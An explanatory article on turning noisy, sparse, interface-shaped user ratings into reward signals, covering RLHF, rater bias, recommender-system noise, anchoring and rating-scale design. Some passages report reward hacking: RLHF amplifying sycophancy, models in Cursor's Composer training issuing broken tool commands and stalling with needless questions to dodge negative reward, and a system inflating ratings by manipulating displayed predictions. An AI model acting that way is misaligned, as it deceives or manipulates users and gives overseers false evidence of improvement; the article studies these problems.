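# Learning a reward signal from users' ratings that are noisy, sparse and shaped by the interface

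## How people's ratings become a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system tries actions, receives a number called the reward signal for each one, and adjusts to increase that number. In chess, the rules determine the reward. No rule determines whether a film recommendation, a translation or a chatbot's answer is good, so developers derive the reward from people's feedback. Explicit feedback includes star ratings, thumbs up or down, and choices between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour that developers interpret as a judgment, such as clicks, watch time or continuing a conversation.

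Users rate outputs in passing while using a product. Labellers judge outputs because a developer has recruited or paid them. The word "rater" covers both.

Human judgments are difficult to use as a reward signal. A person who rates the same film twice may give it two different scores, and most outputs never receive a rating at all. The scale, wording, layout and timing of the rating screen also affect people's answers. A training algorithm receives only the number, so it cannot separate quality from noise or the effects of the interface.

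### The feedback loop

A system produces an output, and some of the people who see it respond through an interface. Software converts their responses into numbers. A training algorithm then changes the system so that its next outputs earn higher numbers, and the cycle repeats.

The code editor Cursor runs a short and direct version of this loop. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified form of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the system shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p - 0.25(1 - p), or p - 0.25. Training on this reward therefore favours showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above one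 in four, and showing nothing otherwise. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The training method, a policy gradient, lets the system vary its choices at random, then makes those that earned high reward more likely and the others less likely. It needs reactions to the current version of the system, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect users' reactions before the next training step. That took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described it, and over 400 million requests a day provided plenty of reactions. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

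In this approach, the user's response is the reward. This suits the few products whose users respond to almost every output within seconds.

### Fitting a reward model first

A reinforcement-learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than a person could practically score. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare segments of an agent's behaviour, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and let the agent learn from the predictions. To save effort, they asked about the pairs on which several copies of the predicting model disagreed most. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from a non-expert was enough for most of their tasks. A survey of the field, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), reports that they needed feedback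 on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

A model of this kind, trained on human judgments to predict the reward of outputs that nobody has judged, is a reward model. Training a system against it is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The version that became standard for chatbots comes from OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors as labellers and worked in three steps:

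1. Labellers wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. This step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all.

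Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting comparisons on the improved model and fitting a new reward model to them. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers noted that the model had learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents it alongside training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and describes how judgments by AI models have replaced part of the human data.

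A comparison yields a choice and no number, so the second step needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden positive strength and assumes that A's chance of winning equals A's share of the combined strength of A and B. If the strength of each answer is exp(r), where r is its reward, the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

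Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Developers fit the reward model by making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. In practice, they minimise the average of -log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all comparisons. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number.

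The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would not change the result, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and an answer may win its comparisons only because the other answers were worse. The formula also leaves out how strongly a labeller prefers one answer to the other. Lambert describes an early labelling screen with eight grades of preference between two answers. The developers still reduced these grades to a simple choice between the answers for training.

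Star ratings are already numbers, so they need no rule to convert them. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on both ratings and comparisons. For ratings they minimised the squared difference between the predicted reward and the score, and for comparisons they used the Bradley-Terry model.

### What a rating contains

It helps to write an observed rating as a sum:

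rating = true quality + rater's habit + interface effect + noise, observed only if the person rates

True quality means whatever the designer wants to measure, expressed on the rating scale. The rater's habit is a personal tendency, such as giving four stars to anything tolerable. The interface effect is the change in a rating caused by the scale, wording, layout, timing or displayed information when the rated item stays the same. Noise is random error that varies from one rating to the next and averages zero. Treating a rating as the sum of these four parts is a simplification, since a layout may sway some people more than others, but it is enough to distinguish the main problems.

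Much of the research on reward learning leaves out the two middle terms, the rater's habit and the interface effect. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) observed that most methods assume people are noisy but unbiased, and called this assumption plainly wrong. They argued that feedback is personal, depends on context and changes over time. The rater's habit corresponds to the personal part, the interface effect is part of the context, and both can change over time. The assumption is popular because learning is simpler when errors cancel out.

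Many experiments make the same assumption. Researchers often replace people with simulated raters and usually add random error to make them realistic. Metz and colleagues, for example, randomly perturbed the underlying rewards, which mostly flips comparisons between segments of similar value, and cautioned that real feedback may also contain biases. Passing such a test shows that a method tolerates noise, but not that it can handle interface effects, because the test doesn't include any.

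Collecting more ratings averages out noise but not bias, which is systematic error. Suppose that answer A is truly better than answer B by 0.2 stars, but B appears in a more attractive layout that adds 0.3 stars to its ratings. As ratings accumulate, the observed gap between A and B tends towards 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1 stars, so B looks better. If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1 star and each answer has n ratings, the standard error of the gap (its typical random deviation) is the square root of 2/n. With 800 ratings each, that is 0.05 stars, so the wrong result is two standard errors from zero and would pass a conventional significance test.

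| Ratings per answer | Standard error of the gap | Chance that A ranks first, same layout | Chance that A ranks first, B's layout adds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 84% | 31% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 98% | 16% |
| 800 | 0.05 | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 3,200 | 0.025 | over 99.9% | 0.003% |

Collecting more ratings makes the developer more certain of the right ranking if both answers appear in the same layout, but more certain of the wrong one if the layouts differ. The developer can't detect this problem from the ratings alone, because a layout bonus of 0.3 stars produces the same numbers as a real advantage of 0.3 stars. The developer has to change how the ratings are collected, for instance by randomly assigning the two layouts to the two answers, so that the bonus falls equally on both and cancels out of the difference between their ratings.

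A rater's habit can act as noise or as bias, depending on who rates what. If raters see items at random, generous and severe people are spread evenly over A and B, and their habits average out. If generous people mostly rate B, its average will be too high no matter how many people rate it. Asking one person to compare A with B avoids this problem because that person's general generosity raises both scores equally and cancels in the difference. The layout effect remains whenever the two answers look different, as does any habit that concerns the answers themselves, such as a taste for long ones.

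Errors that raters share average out more slowly than the table suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider labellers who work for the same vendor under the same strain. If labellers come in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard formula from survey statistics reduces each group's information by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so 1,000 labellers are worth about 48 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure among RLHF labellers, though surveys on attitudes and sensitive subjects have found substantial correlations within groups.

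The condition at the end of the equation, that a rating exists only if the person rates, causes two problems. The first is sparsity, which means that most outputs, or most users, have few ratings or none. The average of an answer's four ratings has a standard error of 0.5 stars, more than twice A's true advantage over B. A reward model reduces this problem by learning from all rated outputs together and predicting scores for the others, but it also carries bias in the ratings into those predictions. If labellers favoured a certain layout in the few answers they saw, the model will tend to give that layout a higher reward in answers no labeller saw.

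Selection bias arises when users' decision to rate depends on what their rating would be. If only delighted and angry users click thumbs up or down, the ratings leave out users with milder reactions. Collecting more ratings from the same people does not help, but a developer who knows each rating's propensity (the probability that it would be given) can weight the ratings to compensate.

### Reliability and validity

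Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, within one rater or between raters, while validity is how well a rating measures what its designer wants it to measure. Noise lowers reliability. The layout bonus in the example lowers validity without lowering reliability. If a developer ran the study again with 800 new ratings for each answer, B would have about a 98% chance of coming out ahead again, so the second round would probably seem to confirm the first.

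Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should ask whether ratings express preferences at all before asking how best to combine them. Behavioural scientists have known for sixty years that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, form preferences on the spot from whatever cues are present, and interpret the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, the inconsistency was systematic. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, which pure noise spread evenly over the annotators would be unlikely to do. However, filtering removes people along with their errors, so part of the shift may reflect whose views remained.

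Whether a discrepancy in ratings counts as noise depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated the behaviour of simulated agents and often gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned similar scores from the simulator. This looks like random error if the simulator's score is the target, but the paper interprets it as a sign that people had preferences the score leaves out. Asking the same people to rate the same behaviour again would help distinguish the two explanations, since differences caused by preferences should recur, unlike random errors.

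### Why optimisation makes bias worse

If a page layout shifts one product's average rating by 0.3 stars, a market researcher comparing it with another product makes a single error of that size. Training compares a great many possible outputs and moves the system towards those with the highest scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because something about it inflates ratings, and training can favour it in either case.

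To see how large this effect can be, suppose a system writes 100 answers to a question, and each answer's score is its true quality plus some inflation from its layout. Quality and inflation are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 stars, and the inflation averages zero. Layout therefore causes no error on average across the answers. But the highest-scoring answer will on average score 1.25 stars above the mean, of which 0.45 comes from quality and 0.80 from layout. With only 10 answers, the best score includes 0.28 stars from quality and 0.49 from layout. Searching more answers does improve quality, but the score overstates the improvement almost threefold. If the feature that inflates the score also lowers quality, as padding does, a wider search can go past the point where quality stops rising, which is called overoptimisation.

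Anyone who watches the reward during training will see only the 1.25. Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* criticises the common practice of treating a rising reward as proof of a better model. It notes that reward models in early RLHF papers typically agreed with human choices on 60 to 75% of the comparisons held out of their training. Some of the mismatches come from disagreement among labellers, and some come from reward model errors that the model being trained can exploit.

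*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general condition for when an idealised form of RLHF makes a behaviour more common. This happens exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(βr) among the outputs the system already produces, where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. When β is small, this means that outputs with the behaviour have a higher average reward than outputs without it. Optimisation amplifies this difference but does not create it, so the cause must lie in the reward. The effect is largest when the system shows the behaviour about half the time, and disappears when it never or always does.

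They tested the condition on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. For each question in which a user voiced a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The 128 scored answers were produced with special instructions, so the 30 to 40% describes the preferences of reward models, not how often chatbots flatter their users.

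Even a slight bias in ratings can matter. RLHF normally includes a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point, and the smaller the penalty's strength, λ, the more a difference in reward changes the system's behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that stress makes labellers choose one of two equally good answers 53% of the time instead of 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this creates a reward gap of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1. Their paper presents a hypothesis with invented values, but the arithmetic holds for a shift of that size from any source, including an interface.

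Optimisation also makes noise more dangerous. Once developers have fitted a reward model, random errors in the training ratings become fixed errors in the model, and a search for high scores will find them as readily as it finds a layout bonus. New ratings of the system's new outputs can correct the model's errors, which is one reason to repeat the second and third steps of RLHF. However, if users give the new ratings through the same screen, those ratings will contain the same interface effect.

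A system can also raise its average reward by changing which outputs receive a score. Cursor later extended its method from Tab to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the same loop of releasing a version, observing users and turning their responses into reward. According to a summary of that post on the developer news site daily.dev, models in training learned to avoid negative rewards, without improving their edits, by issuing broken commands to their software tools and by asking needless questions to put off edits.

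## Films rated twice: user inconsistency and displayed predictions

Film ratings are convenient for measuring noise because researchers can ask people to rate the same film again and compare the answers. A recommender system learns from a user's past ratings to predict how they would rate other films, then suggests those with the highest predictions.

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked 118 people to rate 100 films in three trials. The first two trials were at least a day apart, and the second and third at least 15 days apart. For films that a person marked as seen both times, the root-mean-square error between two trials (the square root of the average squared difference) ranged from 0.557 to 0.637 stars, depending on the pair of trials. People would produce an error of 0.58 stars if they changed a third of their ratings by one star and repeated the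 rest exactly.

Ratings near the middle of the scale are typically less consistent than extreme ones, according to *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), a patent application that followed the study. One likely reason is that a five-star rating can only go down, whereas a three-star rating can move either way.

### Separating noise from changes of taste

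If someone gives a film four stars in one trial and three in the next, the difference may be noise, or the person may have come to like the film less. Three trials allow researchers to separate the two, using a method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. It treats the correlation between two trials as the reliability of the ratings multiplied by the stability of people's tastes over the interval:

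r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Here r12 is the correlation between the ratings in trials 1 and 2, R is the reliability, and s12 is the stability of taste between those trials. The formula for r13 contains both stabilities because taste has to last through both intervals to connect trial 1 with trial 3. Multiplying r12 by r23 and dividing by r13 cancels the stabilities and leaves the reliability:

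R = r12 × r23 / r13

For example, if r12 were 0.903, r23 were 0.899 and r13 were 0.879, the formula would give 0.924, the reliability that Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver reported. The method assumes that ratings are equally reliable in all three trials and that the noise in one trial is unrelated to the noise in the others. The second assumption is doubtful when two trials are only a day apart, because people who remember yesterday's rating may repeat it, which makes their ratings look more reliable than they are.

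A reliability this close to 1 is compatible with an error of more than half a star, because a correlation measures noise relative to the spread of the ratings. If the ratings in two trials have the same mean and the same standard deviation, s, and their correlation is r, the error between the trials is s × √(2(1 - r)). With a standard deviation of 1.3 stars and a correlation of 0.90, that is 0.58 stars. Ratings this reliable distinguish well between films a person loved and films they disliked, but are a poor guide to which of two films the person liked slightly more.

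### The lowest error a predictor can reach

Noise limits how well any system can predict ratings. Herlocker and colleagues speculated about such a limit in 2004 and named it the magic barrier. *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior* (Said and Bellogín, 2018) derives it from a simple model in which each rating is the person's expected rating of the film plus random noise that averages zero. Even the best possible predictor, which would know every expected rating, would miss each actual rating by the amount of the noise, so its root-mean-square error would be the standard deviation of the noise (strictly, the square root of the average variance, since some people and films produce more noise than others). An algorithm with a lower error than this on a test set is probably fitting the noise in that set.

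Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver took the error between trials as the barrier. This is too high if the noise in two trials is independent. When the noise in each rating has variance σ², the difference between two ratings has variance 2σ², so the error between trials is σ√2. Dividing 0.557 and 0.637 by √2 gives a barrier of about 0.39 to 0.45 stars. The undivided figures are the errors of a predictor that repeats the person's previous rating, including its noise. A better predictor would average several earlier ratings.

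Later estimates treat this step differently. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, uses the error between trials without dividing it. Said and Bellogín describe a study in which 306 users of the film site Moviepilot gave 6,299 second opinions on films they had already rated. Their procedure measures how far each rating lies from the average of the two, which gives half the error between trials. This underestimates the noise, because that average is usually closer to the two ratings than the true expected rating is.

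| Calculation | Barrier if the error between trials is 0.557 | Barrier if it is 0.637 |
|---|---|---|
| Error between trials, undivided (Bellogín and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Divided by √2 (independent noise) | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Divided by 2 (Said and Bellogín's procedure) | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Dividing by √2 is correct only if the errors in the two ratings are independent. If people partly repeat their earlier errors from memory, the two ratings differ less than they would with independent errors, and the true barrier is higher than the estimate. The undivided figure would be right if the noise in the two trials had a correlation of 0.5. A real change of taste makes the estimate too high, because it adds to the difference between trials but isn't noise.

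Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, collected more repetitions by having 67 people rate five trailers for films and television shows five times each, with other trailers mixed in to interfere with memory. The rating changed at least once in 213 of the 335 combinations of person and trailer, and for those they calculated a barrier of 0.73 stars. Counting the other 122 as free of noise lowers the figure to 0.58, which is still above 0.45, perhaps because people have less information when they judge a trailer.

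Jasberg and Sizov then applied the noise from their experiment to 2.8 million ratings from the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict users' film ratings, and estimated a barrier of 0.67 stars. The winning entry had an error of 0.8567, compared with about 0.95 for Netflix's own system, so they concluded that a further improvement of about 20% was possible. This assumes that Netflix users rated films as inconsistently as crowdworkers rated trailers. If the barrier for films is nearer 0.4, a larger improvement was possible.

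Collecting more ratings locates the barrier more precisely but does not lower it, because every new rating contains its own noise. Noise also makes good systems hard to compare. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), Jasberg and Sizov scored three simple predictors on the trailer ratings. One predicted each person's average rating of the trailer, another repeated the person's first rating, and the third always predicted three stars. Their ranking changed from trial to trial. The example is somewhat contrived, since repeating the first rating guarantees a perfect score in the first trial, but in general, the closer two systems come to the barrier, the more likely a repeat of the test is to reverse their ranking.

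### Asking people to rate again

A second rating can also serve as a repair. In *Rate it again* (2009), Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues used repeated ratings to remove noise from a dataset before training, and reported very significant improvements in the accuracy of common recommendation algorithms. Their patent application sets out the rule for a film with two ratings from the same person:

1. If the ratings are equal, keep that rating.
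2. If they differ by more than a set threshold, delete the rating from the dataset.
3. If they differ by less, keep the one closer to the middle of the scale.

With a threshold of one star, Amatriain and colleagues turn a five followed by a four into a four, and discard a five followed by a two. They prefer the milder rating because it influences recommendations less, so a mistake does less damage.

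Under the simple noise model, the milder of two ratings of a well-liked film is too low on average, and its root-mean-square error is no smaller than that of a single rating. Their average has no such bias, and its error is smaller than a single rating's by a factor of √2. The patent application allows averaging, but its preferred method keeps a rating that the person actually gave. Keeping the milder rating may still help a recommender system in practice, because noise is more likely to have exaggerated an extreme rating than a mild one, and because deletion removes the worst disagreements.

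Asking every user to rate every film again is impractical, so Amatriain and colleagues looked for the ratings most worth repeating. Repeating extreme ratings improved accuracy more than repeating mild ones, even though mild ratings are less consistent. Extreme ratings have more influence on what the system recommends, and root-mean-square error penalises large mistakes heavily. They also suggest asking each user to repeat a few ratings, then asking only the inconsistent users to repeat more. *Rate it again* concludes that a second rating of an old film may sometimes be worth more than a first rating of a new one. When ratings are sparse, this is a trade-off, since users could have spent the same effort rating a new film.

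Bellogín and colleagues tried to identify inconsistent users without repeated ratings. They called a user coherent if the user's ratings varied little among films that shared a genre or some other feature. On Moviepilot's 100-point scale, a standard algorithm had an error of 20.1 points for the more coherent half of users and 26.3 for the other half. However, a user who gives almost every film the same score counts as coherent and is easy to predict, whether or not that score is informative. The spread of a user's ratings across all films predicted the user's magic barrier (correlation of -0.43) almost as well as the best measure based on film features (-0.46). A developer who discards incoherent users may therefore discard people with strong likes and dislikes.

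Changing the rating screen can reduce noise as people rate. Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues, in *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*, tested a screen that related each new rating to the user's earlier ones by showing examples, and it helped users rate more consistently. But users may partly be copying their earlier judgments, which would make the ratings more reliable without making them more valid. Researchers have been slow to take up these repairs, and *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) still describes noise in users' ratings as a neglected problem.

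### The pull of a displayed prediction

Asking users to rate a film again cannot remove a bias that affects both ratings. Recommender systems often create such a bias by displaying a predicted rating on the screen where users enter their own. Cosley, Lam and colleagues studied this in three experiments on MovieLens, a film recommendation site (*Is seeing believing?*, 2003). They asked users to rate films again, displayed true and false predictions, and varied the rating scale.

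Users rated fairly consistently across the scales, although this test was too small to establish what happens when a live platform redesigns its scale. The displayed prediction had a clearer effect. Users tended to rate towards it whether or not it was accurate. They could also detect systems that manipulated predictions. This offers some protection, because a site that does so may lose its users' trust, but it does not correct the ratings that have already shifted.

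MovieLens users rated films from memory, so they may have relied on the prediction because they had forgotten what they thought. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, reduced this problem by having people rate television programmes immediately after watching them. The displayed rating still influenced their answers, an effect psychologists call anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. The effect was linear over a range of changes to the displayed rating, so doubling the change about doubled the shift in people's ratings.

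The researchers' slides, *Understanding the implications of recommender systems*, give more detail on the first experiment. An invented low rating significantly lowered viewers' ratings, while an invented high rating did not significantly raise them. Viewers gave similar ratings whether they saw the invented rating before or after the programme, so hiding a prediction until the film is over would not be enough to prevent its influence. The invented rating had no significant effect when viewers had reason to think the system unreliable, so their response depended on trust in the system as well as on the number.

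### Seven ways to display the same prediction

If the number on the screen causes the bias, a different display might reduce it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested seven displays in a laboratory experiment. They trained a recommender system on ratings of jokes, then showed each participant some of its predictions unchanged, some raised by one star and some lowered by one star. For jokes shown without a prediction, participants' ratings differed from the system's predictions by only 0.005 stars on average, so the system was close to unbiased.

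The raised and lowered predictions were two stars apart. The table shows the resulting difference in participants' ratings, after subtracting the system's original prediction for each joke, and how much ratings changed per star of difference in the displayed prediction.

| Display | Gap in participants' ratings | Gap per displayed star |
|---|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Vague number | 0.77 | 0.39 |
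| Stars only | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Binary recommendation | 0.45 | 0.22 |

No display removed the bias. Numbers influenced people more than graphics did, and vague numbers influenced them almost as much as precise ones. Bockstedt told Emory Business (2020), in *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, that the effect was particularly pronounced for displays focused on a specific number, but in this experiment using numbers mattered more than being specific. When Adomavicius and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics, the precise number had a significantly larger effect than only two of the other displays in the table, the vague graphic and the binary recommendation. The binary display's smaller effect may partly have a non-psychological cause, because moving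 a prediction by one star does not always change a negative recommendation to a positive one, so participants may sometimes have seen no difference.

A second experiment varied how participants answered as well as what they saw. The gap was 0.79 stars when the display and the answer were both numerical, and 0.70 when both were graphical. When the formats differed, it was 0.55 or 0.49. People seem to find it easier to carry a prediction over into their answer when both use the same scale. This suggests that displaying predictions in one format and collecting ratings in another would be a simple improvement, though ratings would still move by around half a star for every two-star change in the displayed prediction.

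### Retraining on ratings that the system has moved

In a laboratory experiment, the influence ends when the participant submits a rating. On a live site, the rating goes back into the training data. The consequences follow from a simple version of the linear effect. Let μ be the rating a user would give without seeing a prediction, p the displayed prediction, and k the share of the distance between them that the user moves:

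rating = μ + k(p - μ) + noise

The joke experiment suggests a k between about 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose k is 0.3 and a model overestimates films of a certain genre by 0.5 stars relative to the ratings in its training data, because it is too simple to represent the genre well. Its first version trains on ratings users gave before the site displayed predictions. Each later version trains on ratings users gave while looking at the previous version's predictions.

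| Version | True overestimate | Overestimate measured against users' new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Eventually | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Version 1's predictions are 0.5 stars too high, which raises users' ratings by k × 0.5 = 0.15 stars, where k = 0.3. Version 2 learns these raised ratings and adds its own error of 0.5 stars, so it overestimates by 0.65. The overestimate eventually settles at 0.5/(1 - k), or about 0.71 stars. The developer never sees the full overestimate, because the ratings used to check the predictions have moved towards them. The measured error is always 1 - k times the true error.

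The loop does not amplify every mistake. If a false prediction enters once and the system then trains only on the newest ratings, the error shrinks to 30% of its previous size in each round. It persists only if something keeps causing it, such as a weakness in the model or someone who keeps supplying false ratings.

If a system uses ratings as its reward signal and controls the displayed predictions, anchoring also lets it raise its reward by displaying higher ones. With k = 0.3, adding one star to every prediction would raise the average rating by 0.3 stars without improving the recommendations. The experiments suggest that users might notice and stop trusting the predictions, but until then the higher ratings would look like a sign of better recommendations.

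The most direct fix is to hide the prediction until the user has rated the film. A site that keeps its predictions visible can hide them for a random sample of ratings and compare the two groups to estimate k. It can then correct the other ratings with the formula (rating - kp)/(1 - k). For example, if k is 0.3, a rating of 3.3 beside a prediction of 4 becomes (3.3 - 1.2)/0.7 = 3. The correction assumes that k is the same for all users. It also multiplies the noise in each rating by 1/(1 - k), or 1.43 here, so about two corrected ratings provide as much information as one rating from a user who saw no prediction.

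## Changing the rating scale: tests on live platforms

Even when no prediction is displayed, the rating scale limits what users can express. On many marketplaces, nearly everyone gives the top mark, a pattern known as rating inflation. Customers often don't want to harm a seller, and once the top mark is normal, anything lower looks like a complaint.

Inflated ratings contain little information about quality. If an excellent freelancer gets the top mark from 98% of clients and an ordinary one from 94%, each needs about 190 ratings before the gap between them is twice its standard error. With a different scale that lowered the shares to 50% and 20%, each would need only about 18. A system that learns from inflated ratings has the same problem, because almost every output earns the maximum reward.

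### Words in place of numbers

Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, analysed a randomised trial on a large online labour market, where clients hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. The platform added a question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to one of six versions or to a control group. Each version offered six answers:

- numbers from 0 to 5
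- adjectives
- comparisons with what the client had expected
- comparisons with an average freelancer
- the same comparisons, with a statement that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score
- the same comparisons, with the answers in random order

The verbal scales were positively skewed, meaning they offered several degrees of praise. A satisfied client therefore had to decide how good the work was, and could choose an answer below the top one without giving the freelancer a bad rating.

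On the numerical scale, 80.6% of ratings were the highest possible, compared with at most 35.8% on any of the verbal scales. Clients who answered at random would also spread their ratings across the scale, so Garg and Johari checked whether the ratings predicted which freelancers the same client would hire again. Freelancers with a top verbal rating were rehired at 1.56 times the average rate, and those with a top numerical rating at 1.18 times. Overall rehire rates were similar in all the groups, so the wording seems to have changed how clients described freelancers rather than whom they rehired.

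The numerical scale was still useful for identifying bad work. If 80.6% of freelancers were rehired at 1.18 times the average rate, the other 19.4% must have been rehired at only about a quarter of the average rate. But the scale put ordinary and outstanding freelancers together at the top.

A trial of limited length cannot show whether the verbal scales would stay informative. If freelancers' income came to depend on being called outstanding, clients would have the same reason to inflate verbal ratings as they now have to inflate numerical ones.

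### Choosing a scale by how fast it ranks people

Of the many such scales a platform could write, Garg and Johari propose choosing the one that recovers the true ranking of sellers from the fewest ratings. A flatter distribution of answers is not a reliable sign of the best scale. The platform first estimates how often sellers of each quality receive each answer. It then gives each answer a numerical score, ranks sellers by their average score, and calculates how quickly mistakes in the ranking disappear as ratings accumulate. It can vary the scores as well as the wording, for example by making the step from the second-best answer to the best one count for more.

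The chance of ranking two sellers in the wrong order falls roughly exponentially with the number of ratings each has received, n:

P(wrong order) ≈ exp(-rn)

Here r is the learning rate of the scale. With only two possible answers, it has a simple formula. If the better seller receives the higher answer with probability p and the worse seller with probability q, then

r = -2 log(√(pq) + √((1 - p)(1 - q)))

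For the inflated scale in the earlier example, with p = 0.98 and q = 0.94, r is 0.011. For a scale with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, r is 0.105, so that scale needs about a tenth as many ratings for the same accuracy. With many sellers, the hardest pair to separate determines how fast the whole ranking becomes correct.

The method requires a measure of quality that does not come from the scale being tested. The test on the labour market used rehiring. Without such a measure, a platform can tell whether a new scale spreads ratings out, but not whether the spread reflects quality.

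Garg and Johari also compared five sets of adjectives on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The positively skewed set had the lowest learning rate, 0.034, and a set called "extremes" had the highest, 0.077, so the skewed set would need more than twice as many ratings to reach the same accuracy. This result probably differs from the one in the labour market because the paid workers had no freelancer to protect. Extra degrees of praise help when raters crowd towards the top, but they leave fewer answers for distinguishing poor work from mediocre work. Copying a successful scale from another platform may therefore make the ratings less informative.

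### Making users wait before they can like a song

A platform can also keep the same rating options and change how easy each one is to choose. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) studied Piki, a music app that plays 30-second clips and asks users to dislike, like or super-like each one. A super-like saves the song to a playlist. Users must rate each song to reach the next, so the ratings do not come only from people with strong opinions. However, some users receive small payments for rating, which gives them a reason to click through quickly.

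In February 2021 Piki put timers on its rating buttons. The dislike button became active after 3 seconds, the like button after 6 and the super-like button after 12. Users gave more dislikes, and the share who liked every song fell from about 10% to about 3%.

To test whether the ratings had become more informative, Shahout and colleagues predicted each rating from the user's average rating of other songs and other users' average rating of the same song. They counted a dislike as 0, a like as 1 and a super-like as 2. The table shows how much a rating rose when each average was one standard deviation higher.

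| Predictor | Before the timers | After the timers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's ratings of other songs | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| Other users' ratings of the song | 0.065 | 0.114 |

After the change, a rating depended more on the song than it had before, but it still depended over twice as much on who gave it as on the song. Part of the improvement may come from having more ratings per song (an average of 31 after the change and 21 before), although the analysis adjusts for the number of ratings. The ratings also come from different periods and very different numbers of users (396 before and 1,071 after), so other changes in the app's audience could have contributed.

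Piki avoided that problem with a randomised trial, which assigned users to waits of 3, 6 or 9 seconds for the like button and left the other two timers alone. With longer waits, users gave a smaller share of likes, mostly because they gave super-likes instead. Users who had already waited 9 seconds were apparently willing to wait 3 more for the higher rating. The song's effect on a single rating rose from 0.132 with the 3-second wait to 0.149 with 6 seconds and 0.168 with 9. However, when Shahout and colleagues used half of each song's ratings to predict the average of the other half, they found no significant difference between the three groups. The trial had no group without timers, so it doesn't show the effect of introducing a wait.

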